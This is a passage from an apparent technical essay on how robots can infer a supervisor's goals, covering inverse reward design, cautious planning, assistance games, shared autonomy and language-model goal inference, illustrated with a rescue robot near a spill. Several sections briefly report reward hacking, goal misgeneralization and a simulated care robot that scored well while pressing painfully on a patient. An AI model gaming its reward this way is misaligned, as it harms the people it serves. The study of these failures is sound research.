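This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers a reward from demonstrated behaviour. The agent computes how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times. β is larger when the agent assumes a more skilled designer.

### The spill and the planning rule

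Every building in the engineer's tests was dry, so the reward he wrote gives no evidence about what weight spills should have. Suppose the robot considers a weight of 0 for a harmless puddle, −10 for a solvent, and +1 for a decontaminating foam that would clean its tracks. If these weights are equally likely before the robot takes the written reward into account, they are equally likely afterward.

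A shortcut across one spill cell saves two minutes, which is worth 4 points.

| Weight on the spill | Gain from crossing instead of going round |
|---|---|
| 0 | +4 |
| −10 | −6 |
| +1 | +5 |
| Average | +1 |
| Worst case | −6 |

A robot that maximises the average reward drives through the spill. It has exactly the uncertainty it ought to have, but this makes no difference, because planning for the average is the same as planning with a single weight of −3. A robot that plans for the worst case compares −6 with 0 and goes round. Its rule is to choose the trajectory whose lowest score, over all the candidate weights, is highest:

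ξ* = argmax over ξ of [ min over w of w·φ(ξ) ]

Uncertainty about the objective therefore protects the building only if the robot also plans cautiously. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) shows the same switch in a small grid where the learner knows the reward of every cell but one. When the learner planned with the average reward, it cut through the unknown cell, because that route had an expected value of 8.0 against 5.2 for the detour. When it subtracted two standard deviations from the uncertain reward, the value of cutting through fell to 2.7 and it took the detour.

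Using the average is reasonable if the probabilities are right, since a robot that always took the detour would lose a point per spill in the long run. But the one-third probabilities here come from ignorance, because nobody has counted how often such patches turn out to be solvent. A robot in a hazardous place may also meet too few spills for the gains to make up for one permanent loss.

### Lavaland

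Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland, which has four kinds of terrain: target, dirt, grass and lava. The robot should reach a target quickly and avoid grass and lava, but the designer does not think of lava when writing the reward. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared the share of runs that touched lava for a robot that took the written reward literally and for robots that inferred a posterior over the intended reward and planned for the worst case.

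The simplest version was equivalent to the spill example, because the robot had a lava indicator that never came on during training. Another version gave the robot two terrain sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, one sensor read lava as a target and the other read it as grass. The robot could not tell from training which sensor the reward should depend on, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised. In both versions, inverse reward design reduced contact with lava.

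The harder versions had no lava indicator. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer intended rewards of +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had two ways to turn these into a reward function. One was to fit a linear function directly to 1,000 sample readings, which gave results close to those of the simple versions. The robot avoided lava although nobody had told it about lava, because reward functions that would penalise lava's unusual readings were as likely as the one the designer wrote.

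When the designer instead trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attached rewards to those labels, every method did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labelled it as a target. Inference was also harder because the robot had to explain behaviour based on labels using a reward that was linear in the raw readings. This is worrying for the valve robot if its vision system has to label every surface as floor, stair or wall.

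The Lavaland experiments tested the inference and the planning, but not the assumption about designers, because no human designers took part. In the simple versions, the researchers chose the written reward at random.

### Worst case compared with what?

A worst-case planner needs a reference point, and changing that point can reverse its decision. The spill calculation set the detour to 0 and measured crossing against it. If we set crossing to 0 instead, the detour is worth −4, +6 or −5, depending on the candidate. Its worst case is now −5, so the cautious robot drives through the spill, even though the building and the candidates are the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, in general, the option set to zero wins unless every candidate prefers the other one.

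"Inverse Reward Design" tests three reference points. The first sets the value of the starting state to zero, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. The second uses the average features from training, so the robot falls back on familiar behaviour. The third compares each trajectory with all the others available. The second worked best in Lavaland. The paper attributes this to the similarity between the training and test maps, and expects the right choice to depend on the situation. In the damaged plant, both staying put and carrying on as usual could be dangerous.

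They also found that the robot was safer when it took the worst case separately for each step rather than once for the whole trajectory. The robot's limited sample of candidates is more likely to include one that penalises lava than one that penalises every dangerous terrain at once. Taking the worst case at each step also makes the robot more cautious, since it may guard against several candidates that cannot all be true.

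Planning to minimise regret avoids the reference-point problem. The regret of a choice is the reward it loses compared with the best choice under the same candidate. The largest possible regret is 6 for crossing, if the spill is solvent, and 5 for the detour, if it is foam. A robot that minimises the largest regret therefore takes the detour, whichever option is assigned the value zero. If the shortcut saved 5 points instead of 4, the robot would cross, so this rule gives some weight to missed opportunities.

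*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies regret to training. It proves that an agent can learn to pursue the wrong goal when training approximately maximises the expected score, but not when training minimises the largest expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based training methods were less susceptible to this problem than standard training, although they did not always find the policy the theory requires.

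### What the method assumes

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. In the plant, the unfamiliar shape on the floor might be the missing worker, and a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would avoid him too. The researchers suggest instead using the posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions.

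They also consider only rewards that are linear in the features, and the agent can infer an objective only if it is one of the candidates. If Lavaland had described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would have matched what the designer wanted. Computing time is another limit, because the inference involves solving many planning problems.

Their model of human error is also simple, because it allows for random mistakes but not consistent ones. The person in the previous section rewards the left switch because she wrongly believes it leads to the safe state. A robot that knows the real wiring, but not her mistake, would see that the switch leads to the unsafe state and conclude that she wanted to end up there.

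The designer may also be working from someone else's wishes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) studied 11 practitioners who had to choose reward functions to suit another person's preferences. In such cases, the written objective is evidence of how the practitioner understood those preferences. The valve robot's objective is therefore evidence of what the engineer understood, but only weak evidence of what the safety officer at the gate wants.

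### Getting more evidence before deployment

A designer can supply better evidence by writing more than one objective. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each training environment, then multiplied the likelihoods of those rewards to infer a common objective. The designer can then fix the reward for one building without making it worse for another.

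In studies with a grid world and a robot arm, people took 51.4% less time on average when they wrote a separate reward for each environment than when they wrote one reward for all of them. The separate rewards also led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. However, the 30 participants in the grid-world study saw the correct path and had to find weights that reproduced it. That study therefore showed that people could turn a known goal into numbers more easily, but it did not test whether they could work out what they wanted.

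In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues have the agent ask the designer to choose from small sets of reward functions. In their example, Alice is programming a flight-booking agent. She adjusts its reward until it picks a $7 nonstop flight, but forgets to penalise overnight flights because the agent never wrongly picks one. Plain inverse reward design learns only that the $7 flight is best. The active version asks her to choose between a reward function that would make the agent book a $6 overnight flight and one that would make it book an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but choosing the $8 one shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

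Comparisons between second-best options can carry a lot of information. If a perfectly rational designer picks the best of five reward functions, there are five possible answers. If she compares them in pairs until she has ranked them all, there are 120. The agent chooses its question by expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average over r* of H(answer | r*)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and r* is the true reward. The gain is large when the agent cannot predict the designer's answer but the designer could easily give it.

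In tests with simulated designers, asking small questions led to better performance in new environments than plain inverse reward design after about five answers. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method still cannot learn a weight for a feature missing from the training environment. Alice could compare overnight flights because her training set contained some, but the valve robot's engineer could answer any number of questions about dry buildings without revealing anything about solvent.

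To fix that, the agent has to change the environment. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the robot search a large collection of simulated environments for the one from which it would learn most about the objective. The designer looks at how the robot behaves there and revises the reward, and the robot updates its posterior and searches again. If the designer notices a missing feature and adds it, the program reinterprets all the earlier rewards with that feature included.

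They tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. In a study with 14 robotics experts, the car broke fewer driving rules in new environments when its rewards came from this method than when they were written for random environments or for the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful cases looked easy, such as a road with only two other vehicles where the car crashed.

This method uses the designer's limited attention well because the program picks out the few simulated missions worth judging, while the earlier estimate of 23,000 assumed that someone would judge them all. The designer can also answer without time pressure, whereas questions during the task use up time and battery. But the collection of missions still has to include the spill. He and Dragan say that their method works best when the development environments include every scenario the robot will later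 meet.

### Caution learned from demonstrations

The same reasoning applies when people show a robot what to do instead of writing a reward, whether in training or through their behaviour during the task. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) had a person drive a simulated ground robot, mostly on asphalt, through a part of a village with no mud. They then sent the robot across other parts of the village that had mud.

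Their program considered 64 reward functions, with weights from −2 to 1 on grass, mud and asphalt. If the uncertainty about a terrain's weight exceeded a threshold, the robot would use the lowest possible weight for it. Otherwise it would use the average. This gives a single reward function before the mission starts, so planning takes less computation than it would with many candidates.

| Test route | Time in mud, standard method | Time in mud, cautious method | Path length, standard method | Path length, cautious method |
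|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 21% | 327 | 336 |
| 2 | 17% | 0% | 267 | 436 |
| 3 | 90% | 0% | 465 | 455 |

The cautious figures are for the version that started with no preference between terrains. A version with more informative starting assumptions cut the time in mud on the first route to 6%. The standard method had given mud a weight of zero because it had encountered none, and so ranked it above grass. Avoiding the mud on the second route made the path 63% longer.

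However, the robot avoided the mud because of its average weight for mud, −0.69, rather than the safety rule. Ellis and colleagues set the rule's threshold at 0.99, and the uncertainty about mud was 0.981, so the rule did not apply. The average was negative partly because the candidate weights ranged from −2 to 1. An agent that plans with averages can therefore behave safely if its designer gives it pessimistic enough starting assumptions about the unknown. The robot also had a category for mud and perfect labels from the simulator, so it avoided the problem that made the classifier fail in Lavaland.

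### Work since 2025

Bajgar and colleagues have made this kind of inference practical in larger problems. Their program first infers the long-run value of each action and then derives the rewards from those values, so it doesn't have to solve a new planning problem for every candidate reward. It can learn from raw images of Atari games. It learns from demonstrations, but the approximation that turns a written reward into demonstrations could in principle connect the two methods.

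A cautious agent also needs to estimate its own uncertainty accurately. In 100 random grid worlds, the program's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, while those of an earlier fast method did so only 52% of the time. Caution brought little benefit in these tests. It reduced the average true score from 70.8 to 66.9, where 100 is optimal, and raised the average over the worst tenth of cases only from 49.0 to 49.7, which is within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues also found that, when setting β, it is safer to assume slightly too little skill in the demonstrator than too much.

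Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst case without listing candidates. They start from a reference policy, a known way of behaving, and assume that the true reward has a correlation r with the written one in the situations this policy encounters. They prove that a new policy improves on the reference policy's true reward by at least:

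r·G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²)

G is the new policy's average written reward, scaled so that the reference policy has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. D measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. If G is 1 and D is 2, a correlation of 0.9 between the written and true rewards guarantees an improvement of at least 0.46. With a correlation of 0.3, the bound is −0.65, so the new policy might be worse than the reference policy. The weaker the correlation, the closer the agent has to stay to the reference policy.

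In tests that included traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case scores than an earlier method and stayed competitive on the true reward. But there is no principled way yet to choose r, and they set it by trying several values. The guarantee also covers only policies that stay within situations the reference policy visits, so it would not apply once the valve robot drove into the spill. To limit excessive caution, they tried assuming that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features. This helped when the list of features was right, but much of the advantage disappeared when the true reward depended on a feature missing from the list.

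Shi and Knox (2026) develop the questioning approach further in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. They help non-experts turn a task description into measurable features, then ask for preferences to narrow down the weights, keeping every set of weights that fits the answers so far.

The designer may now be a language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a robot with it in simulation, and revises the reward based on the results. This automates the trial and error that inverse reward design assumes. The rewards often produced high benchmark scores, but two of the researchers watched the resulting behaviour and judged much of it unnatural, including that of all nine walking and crawling policies that scored above 75%. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch,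 but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Inverse reward design relies on the designer recognising good behaviour, but in many of these systems an automatic score decides which reward function is kept. An agent given the care robot's reward could infer which behaviour scores well on the benchmark, but it would have no evidence about how hard the patient wanted to be scratched.

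## Inferring the goal from what the supervisor says and does

The engineer's reward function contains no information about the spill or the missing worker, but the safety officer at the gate can see the robot's video and knows about the roll call. If she steers the robot towards the locker room, tells it to hurry or stops it at the edge of the wet patch, she reveals something about what she wants. To reason backwards from these signals to her goal, the robot needs a model of how a person with a given goal would behave.

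### The noisy-rational model

The usual model assumes that people tend to choose the better action for their goal but sometimes choose a worse one. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it in the standard form:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The value of an action is the total reward the person can expect from taking it and then continuing towards the goal. Inverse reward design applies the same formula to the designer's choice of a reward function. Here the supervisor instead chooses a joystick movement, and β measures how reliably she picks the better one.

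Suppose the robot reaches a junction with the valve to the left and the locker room to the right, and gives each goal a probability of 50%. A command to turn towards the supervisor's real goal is worth one point more to her than a command to turn away from it. If β is 0.85, she steers towards her goal 70% of the time and away from it 30% of the time. Each command to turn left therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the valve by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3.

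| Commands to the left | Valve | Locker room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% |

One command to the right would then bring the probability that the valve is the goal back down to 84%. With β at 3, a single command to the left would be enough to raise it to 95%, so one accidental command would strongly affect the robot's estimate.

The calculation also assumes that each command is a separate decision. If the software sampled one push of the joystick ten times and counted ten commands, it would calculate a 99.98% probability that the valve is her goal.

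### Acting on an uncertain estimate

Many systems wait until one goal is likely enough to act on, then help with that goal alone. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, call this approach predict-then-act. Its weakness is that the agent may not be confident about the goal until the person has nearly finished. In their feeding experiment, a predict-then-act system took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help, and helped for only 31% of the time.

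Shared autonomy is a broader term for arrangements in which a person and an autonomous system act together towards the person's goal. In Javdani and colleagues' version, the robot weighs every goal by its current probability and picks the action with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of an action = sum over goals of P(goal) × cost of finishing if that is the goal

If the valve and the locker room both lie beyond the same fire door, driving to the door shortens both routes, so the robot can do it even when each is 50% likely to be the goal. At the junction, each metre to the left brings the robot a metre closer to the valve and takes it a metre further from the locker room. If p is the probability that the valve is the goal, each metre to the left shortens the remaining route by an expected 2p − 1 metres. This is zero at 50%, 0.4 metres at 70% and about 0.85 metres at 93%. Because the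 expected benefit grows steadily with p, the robot doesn't need a threshold for when to start helping.

The exact problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see part of the state, here the goal. Solving it exactly is impractical for a moving arm, so Javdani and colleagues assume that the robot will know the goal for certain after the next step. This makes the calculation fast enough to run 50 times a second. It also means the robot never acts just to learn more about the goal, which they consider acceptable because the user is constantly steering anyway. That reasoning would not hold for a supervisor whose radio link keeps dropping.

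The robot also updated the probabilities only from the user's own inputs. If it had treated its assisted movement as evidence, it would have drifted towards a goal it already favoured, and the drift would have made it still more confident in that goal.

In the first study, ten people with robotics experience used joysticks to guide a robot arm to a canteen, a block or a cup. They finished faster and moved the joysticks less than they did with a predict-then-act system. But they felt less in control, and one of them said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". On average they leaned towards the predict-then-act system, although the difference was not statistically significant.

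In the second, harder task, twenty-two people tried to line up a fork with one of three bites of food, using a joystick that could control only two directions of movement at a time. They succeeded more often and finished sooner with shared autonomy than with direct control or predict-then-act, and this time they preferred it to predict-then-act. Much of the benefit came early, when the robot turned the fork downwards and moved towards the plate, because those movements served all three bites. Full autonomy was faster still, but the robot chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted.

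The feeding study also revealed a fault that would matter more in a damaged building. When the camera's estimate of a bite's position was slightly off, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the user tried to correct it. The user's intended spot was not among the robot's candidate goals, so the robot could not properly interpret the corrections. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot detect such struggles and assist less when they occur.

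A robot can also use an inferred goal to stay out of the way. In a gift-wrapping task, a person tied a ribbon round each of four boxes while a robot stamped them. The robot estimated which box the person would take next and moved towards the others. People spent less time waiting and less time with their hands dangerously close to the robot's than when the robot committed to one prediction. The effect on total time was mixed, partly because a robot that commits early can plan a more efficient movement.

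### Corrections as evidence

A correction is informative because it usually takes the person some effort. Suppose the robot starts across the wet patch. As before, crossing is worth 4 points more than going round if the liquid is harmless and 6 points less if it is a solvent, and the supervisor thinks she knows which it is. The effort of taking over the joystick is equivalent to losing 1 point. Under the noisy-rational model with β at 0.5, she intervenes with probability 0.92 if she thinks the liquid is a solvent and 0.08 if she thinks it is harmless. If the two were equally likely before, the robot should be 92% sure the liquid is a solvent once she takes over.

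The same calculation applies whether the supervisor uses the joystick, pushes the robot by hand or says "go round it". The robot estimates how likely she would be to do that under each candidate goal. The probabilities will differ between these inputs, since speaking takes less effort than pushing and a short phrase can be ambiguous.

Her silence is evidence too, but only if she could have intervened. If she watches the robot drive on and does nothing, the probability of solvent falls to 8%. If the video has frozen or she is on the telephone to the hospital, she is equally likely to stay silent whether or not there is solvent, so the robot should not change its estimate. A robot in a hazardous place therefore needs to know whether its supervisor can see what it is doing before it treats silence as approval.

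### Assistance games

So far the robot has assumed that the supervisor pursues her goal without paying attention to what the robot is learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) drops this assumption and describes the situation as a two-player game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It is a Markov decision process in which both players act, and the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and the goal θ. The players start with the same probabilities for θ.

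Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows θ, so the robot has to find out what she wants in order to do well. If it learns that she wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for her rather than for itself.

The human now has a reason to teach the robot. In the paper's example, she and the robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She first makes two items, in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

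If she does what is best on her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, guesses an average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. For someone who prefers staples, making one of each is better whenever 51 is more than 92(1 − θ), that is, when θ is above about 0.45.

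An efficient demonstration is therefore not always the most informative one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues confirmed this in simulation, with a robot that watched someone drive around a grid and then took over. When a simulated expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, the robot learned little about anywhere else. It performed better after watching a simulated teacher visit both good areas. The robot learned most when it expected the human's behaviour to be moderately noisy, because no demonstration could teach it anything if it assumed random behaviour, and many different goals would lead to the same path if it assumed perfect behaviour.

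In a simulated kitchen, Malik and colleagues found that a person can teach a robot her goal by doing nothing. The human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot starts by preparing meat, which both recipes need. In the best joint solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. When she does nothing, the robot infers that she wants a sandwich, because she would have prepared tomatoes for soup. This pair always made the right dish, while a robot that assumed she was acting alone got it wrong up to half the time.

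A safety officer would probably need practice to signal like that in an emergency. When the simulated humans in the kitchen did not teach, the pair made the right dish only about 70% of the time, and about 40% if the humans also made random mistakes. Malik and colleagues found some encouraging signs in a small pilot study that people do teach robots this way, but they call it very preliminary.

The robot also has a reason to ask questions, even if nobody programmed it to be curious or polite. Crossing the wet patch was worth 4, −6 or 5 points, depending on which of the three liquids it was, for an average of 1 point. Suppose the supervisor can identify the liquid in half a minute, and the robot loses 1 point in that time because of the leak. The robot can then cross when it is safe and go round, for 0 points, when it isn't. Asking is worth (4 + 0 + 5)/3 − 1 = 2 points on average, which is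 more than crossing without asking, so the robot should ask.

The resulting caution is limited. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the human can no longer act, the robot's best policy is to maximise the average reward over the goals it still considers possible. A robot that has lost contact with its supervisor would therefore drive through the spill, unless its designer had added a separate rule such as planning for the worst case.

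### How far solvers have got

The game is difficult to solve because each player's best action depends on how the other will interpret it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that it reduces to a POMDP with a single decision-maker, who chooses the robot's action together with a rule that tells the human what to do for every possible goal. The number of choices at each step is then:

(human actions)^(possible goals) × (robot actions)

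With three actions each and four goals, that is 81 × 3 = 243 choices. With ten goals it is more than 177,000.

Malik and colleagues removed the exponential part of the computation. Since the human knows the goal, a program can work out her best response to each robot plan directly, without trying every rule she might follow. Their method also allows her response to be noisily rational instead of perfect, which the original method did not. With two ingredients and three recipes, the solution time fell from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a problem with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

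*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tackled a problem much larger than these tiny ones: helping someone build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The person can see a blueprint but the assistant can't, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

A standard trial-and-error learning method did badly. Early in training, almost every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to do very little. Even after the researchers adjusted the training, it built at most 7% of the house. One adjustment was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from building in order to place the blocks itself, which it has no reason to do when the reward is shared.

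AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. A search procedure, adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero, then uses those predictions to plan the assistant's actions. In simulation, this assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that expert.

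The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the rest. Participants singled this out for praise. The assistant could build first and learn afterwards because a wrong block in Minecraft takes one action to remove, but the method would have to be much more careful with solvent.

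The study also tested how well different models predicted real players. A simulated human trained to maximize reward, with some randomness, approximates the noisy-rational model. It finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%, and it predicted their individual actions very poorly. A model that only imitated recorded players predicted their actions well but built too slowly because its small errors accumulated. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and finished 26% in the same time. The recordings covered only 18 sessions from five people, so a usable model of a particular group of operators may not need a huge amount of data.

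This is fairly strong evidence against relying on the noisy-rational model alone for long tasks. The model may still be good enough for choosing between two corridors, where the robot only has to determine which goal makes a command more likely.

### Goals held as sentences

A list of blueprints or rooms cannot express a goal such as "find him, but don't spread that stuff into the control room". *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) stores each candidate goal as an ordinary sentence. To estimate how likely a person with that goal would be to say what the user has just said, it tells a language model to play that person and reads off the probability the model assigns to the user's exact words.

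Suppose the supervisor says, "His jacket's still on the hook." The model might give her words a log-probability of −20 if she wants to find the worker, −24 if she wants the valve closed, and −22 if it plays a person with no stated goal. Taking exponentials and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 87%, 2% and 12%.

When the conversation starts, the list contains only the option with no stated goal, which Ma and colleagues call "Unspecified". If "Unspecified" is ever the most likely option, none of the listed goals explains the supervisor's words well, so the program asks a language model to propose new ones. For example, if the supervisor said "Mind the drums by the door", neither of the two goals above would make that sentence likely, and the program might add the goal of protecting the drums. The program also removes goals that have stayed unlikely for several rounds. It then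 plans actions that suit the few most probable goals.

In a separate test of the inference step, the program had to match an answer to the right goal among 20 candidates. It was right 94.4% of the time, and 93.2% when "Unspecified" was also on the list. A larger language model did worse, at 88.3% and 86.4%.

Ma and colleagues then had the full system converse with ten simulated grocery shoppers and five simulated owners of a household robot, and compared it with two simpler versions. The first kept a list of goals but had a language model directly pick the most likely one. The second kept no list and chose actions directly from the conversation. The full system clearly beat the first. A language-model judge rated it better than the second at shopping, but human judges found no significant difference, and neither kind of judge found one in the household tasks.

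So there is little evidence yet that an explicit posterior produces better actions than letting a language model read the conversation and act on it directly. The posterior's advantage for hazardous work would be that it gives the robot a number for how unsure it is, which the robot can use when deciding whether to act. That is useful only if the number is accurate. The tests measured whether the most probable goal was right and whether the final shopping basket made sense, but not whether goals given a probability of 90% were right nine times out of ten. Language models also played the shoppers and owners, and they may be easier than real people for another language model to understand. The models date from 2024, so newer ones might do better.

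### Goals taken from the scene

Operators often say nothing while they drive, so a robot may have to identify candidate goals from its surroundings. *Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) describes GUIDER, a system that does this for a wheeled robot with an arm. The UK's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority funded the work. Chiou also led the report on the German nuclear emergency exercise.

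While the operator drives, GUIDER keeps a score for every 5-centimetre square of the map. It calculates where the robot would be in 5, 10 and 30 seconds at its current velocity and raises the scores near those points, particularly where the map shows something the operator might want to reach. The scores fade with time, so recent commands count most. GUIDER predicts that the operator is heading for the square with the highest score.

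When the robot arrives, the operator can start a 35-second scan of the area. Software picks out the objects that stand out in the camera image and checks whether each would fit between the gripper's jaws, which open to 85 millimetres. Each object has a score that rises as the operator moves the arm if the gripper is close and approaching, and falls otherwise. The researchers set these rules by hand, so the scores are not Bayesian posterior probabilities.

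Five people each did five tasks in a simulated warehouse. Contreras and colleagues then replayed the recordings through GUIDER and two earlier predictors, which, unlike GUIDER, received a list of possible goals. Once GUIDER had identified the right destination, its prediction stayed correct for a median of 100% of the remaining drive, compared with 87% for the earlier navigation method. The gap was widest, at 100% versus 60.5%, in a task where someone redirected the operator to another area on arrival.

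For the arm, the two methods were about equally steady overall. GUIDER did clearly better when operators tried to grasp a coffee can that was too big for the gripper and then had to take a piece of fruit instead. It identified the fruit 23.6 seconds before the grasp, compared with 7.8 seconds for the other method, because its size check had already ruled out the can.

These results are promising for a system that nobody has to supply with goals, but GUIDER only made predictions after the event and never helped an operator during a task. Its candidate goals are also limited to places and graspable objects, so it could not represent a wish to keep solvent out of the control room. One of its rules would be risky in a rescue. An object that the camera software initially rates as insignificant can never score above 0.30, however directly the operator heads for it, and a person under dust and rubble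 might well get that rating.

### Why behaviour alone does not fix the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise the main objection to goal inference. What people do depends on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part the planner, which includes all of a person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any goal, some planner would turn that goal into that behaviour.

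Suppose the supervisor always steers towards the missing worker. At least four explanations fit everything she does:

- She wants to reach him and steers well.
- She wants to avoid him and gets every decision exactly backwards.
- She wants nothing in particular and steers that way regardless.
- She wants only to make those exact movements of the joystick.

More observations won't distinguish between the four explanations, because all four predict the same movements in every situation. The noisy-rational formula has this ambiguity because reversing the signs of both β and the values leaves exp(β × value) unchanged. If the robot had set β to −0.85 in the junction example, then after three commands to the left it would have given the valve a 7% probability of being the goal instead of 93%.

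Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either, because it favours the absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner together. Describing someone who wants the exact opposite and errs every time takes only a couple more minus signs than describing someone sensible. The last two explanations are simpler still, since they need little beyond a record of the behaviour itself. A realistic account of a person is longer because it has to specify when and how much she overreacts, forgets and miscalculates.

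The milder versions of this problem are more worrying, because nobody would build a robot that assumed its supervisor always fails. Suppose the video reaches the gate two seconds late, so the supervisor keeps turning for too long and the robot ends up pointing at the locker room. Her commands could mean that she wants the valve and oversteers, or that she wants the locker room and steers well. A robot that expects only random errors will infer that she wants the locker room, and it will become more confident each time she oversteers.

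Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring goals. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose building a minimal set of them into machines. They also point to a method that starts from the noisy-rational model and adapts it to a person's systematic errors.

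Most of the systems above already make such assumptions. A robot that considers only the valve and the locker room has assumed that the supervisor doesn't want the gas to spread, which is very safe to assume of a trained officer at an accident. The robot also has to assume that she usually means what she says, because speech is a form of behaviour and the theorem applies to it too.

If designers already know what people are trying to do, they can also measure their errors. Laidlaw and colleagues could do this because they had given each player a blueprint. An emergency service could tell operators in a training exercise which room to reach, delay the video by two seconds and record how far they oversteer. The robot could then use those records to interpret the same error in a real accident. This assumes that the operators were trying to do as they were told, which seems safe, and that they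 make similar errors under real stress, which is doubtful.

The objection is therefore strongest as a warning about confidence. A posterior of 93% is conditional on the model of the supervisor, and if a wrong model predicts her behaviour as well as the right one does, no amount of observation will show that it is wrong.

### Helping without inferring a goal

A rival approach avoids the problem by not inferring a goal at all. The agent tries to keep as many possibilities as it can open to the person and leaves the choice to her. Researchers call the usual measure empowerment. In the simplest case, where actions have certain results, it is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about within a given time:

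empowerment = log₂(number of outcomes within reach)

Suppose a fallen shelf blocks the way to the locker room, so that from the junction the supervisor can send the robot only to the valve or back to the exit. Her empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the robot pushes the shelf aside, she has three options, and her empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The robot can calculate that this helps her without knowing whether she will want to send it to the locker room. For the same reason, it would not use up its battery on one errand if that made the others impossible.

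Simpler forms of help that need no goal have long existed. Javdani and colleagues mention controllers that steer an operator away from obstacles, and "virtual fixtures" in surgical robots, which hold the surgeon's movements to a chosen path such as a straight line. They add that these methods generally need an operator who can control many directions of movement at once, which users of a simple joystick cannot do.

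Preserving the supervisor's options has advantages in an accident. The robot needs a model of what she can do, but not of how she chooses, so it does not matter if she oversteers or leaves something unsaid. If she changes her mind, the robot does not have to infer her goal again.

However, counting options itself requires a value judgement about which outcomes count as different. If the robot counts every parking position in a wide corridor as a separate outcome, it may value clearing that corridor more than opening the one door that leads to the worker. The measure also scores the ability to open a chemical store the same as the ability to close the valve.

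A robot that only preserves options also needs someone to choose among them. If the radio fails after three commands to the left, a robot that infers goals can head for the valve with 93% confidence, though it risks abandoning a man in the locker room. One that only preserves options has no reason to prefer the valve, so it may wait at the junction while the gas keeps leaking.

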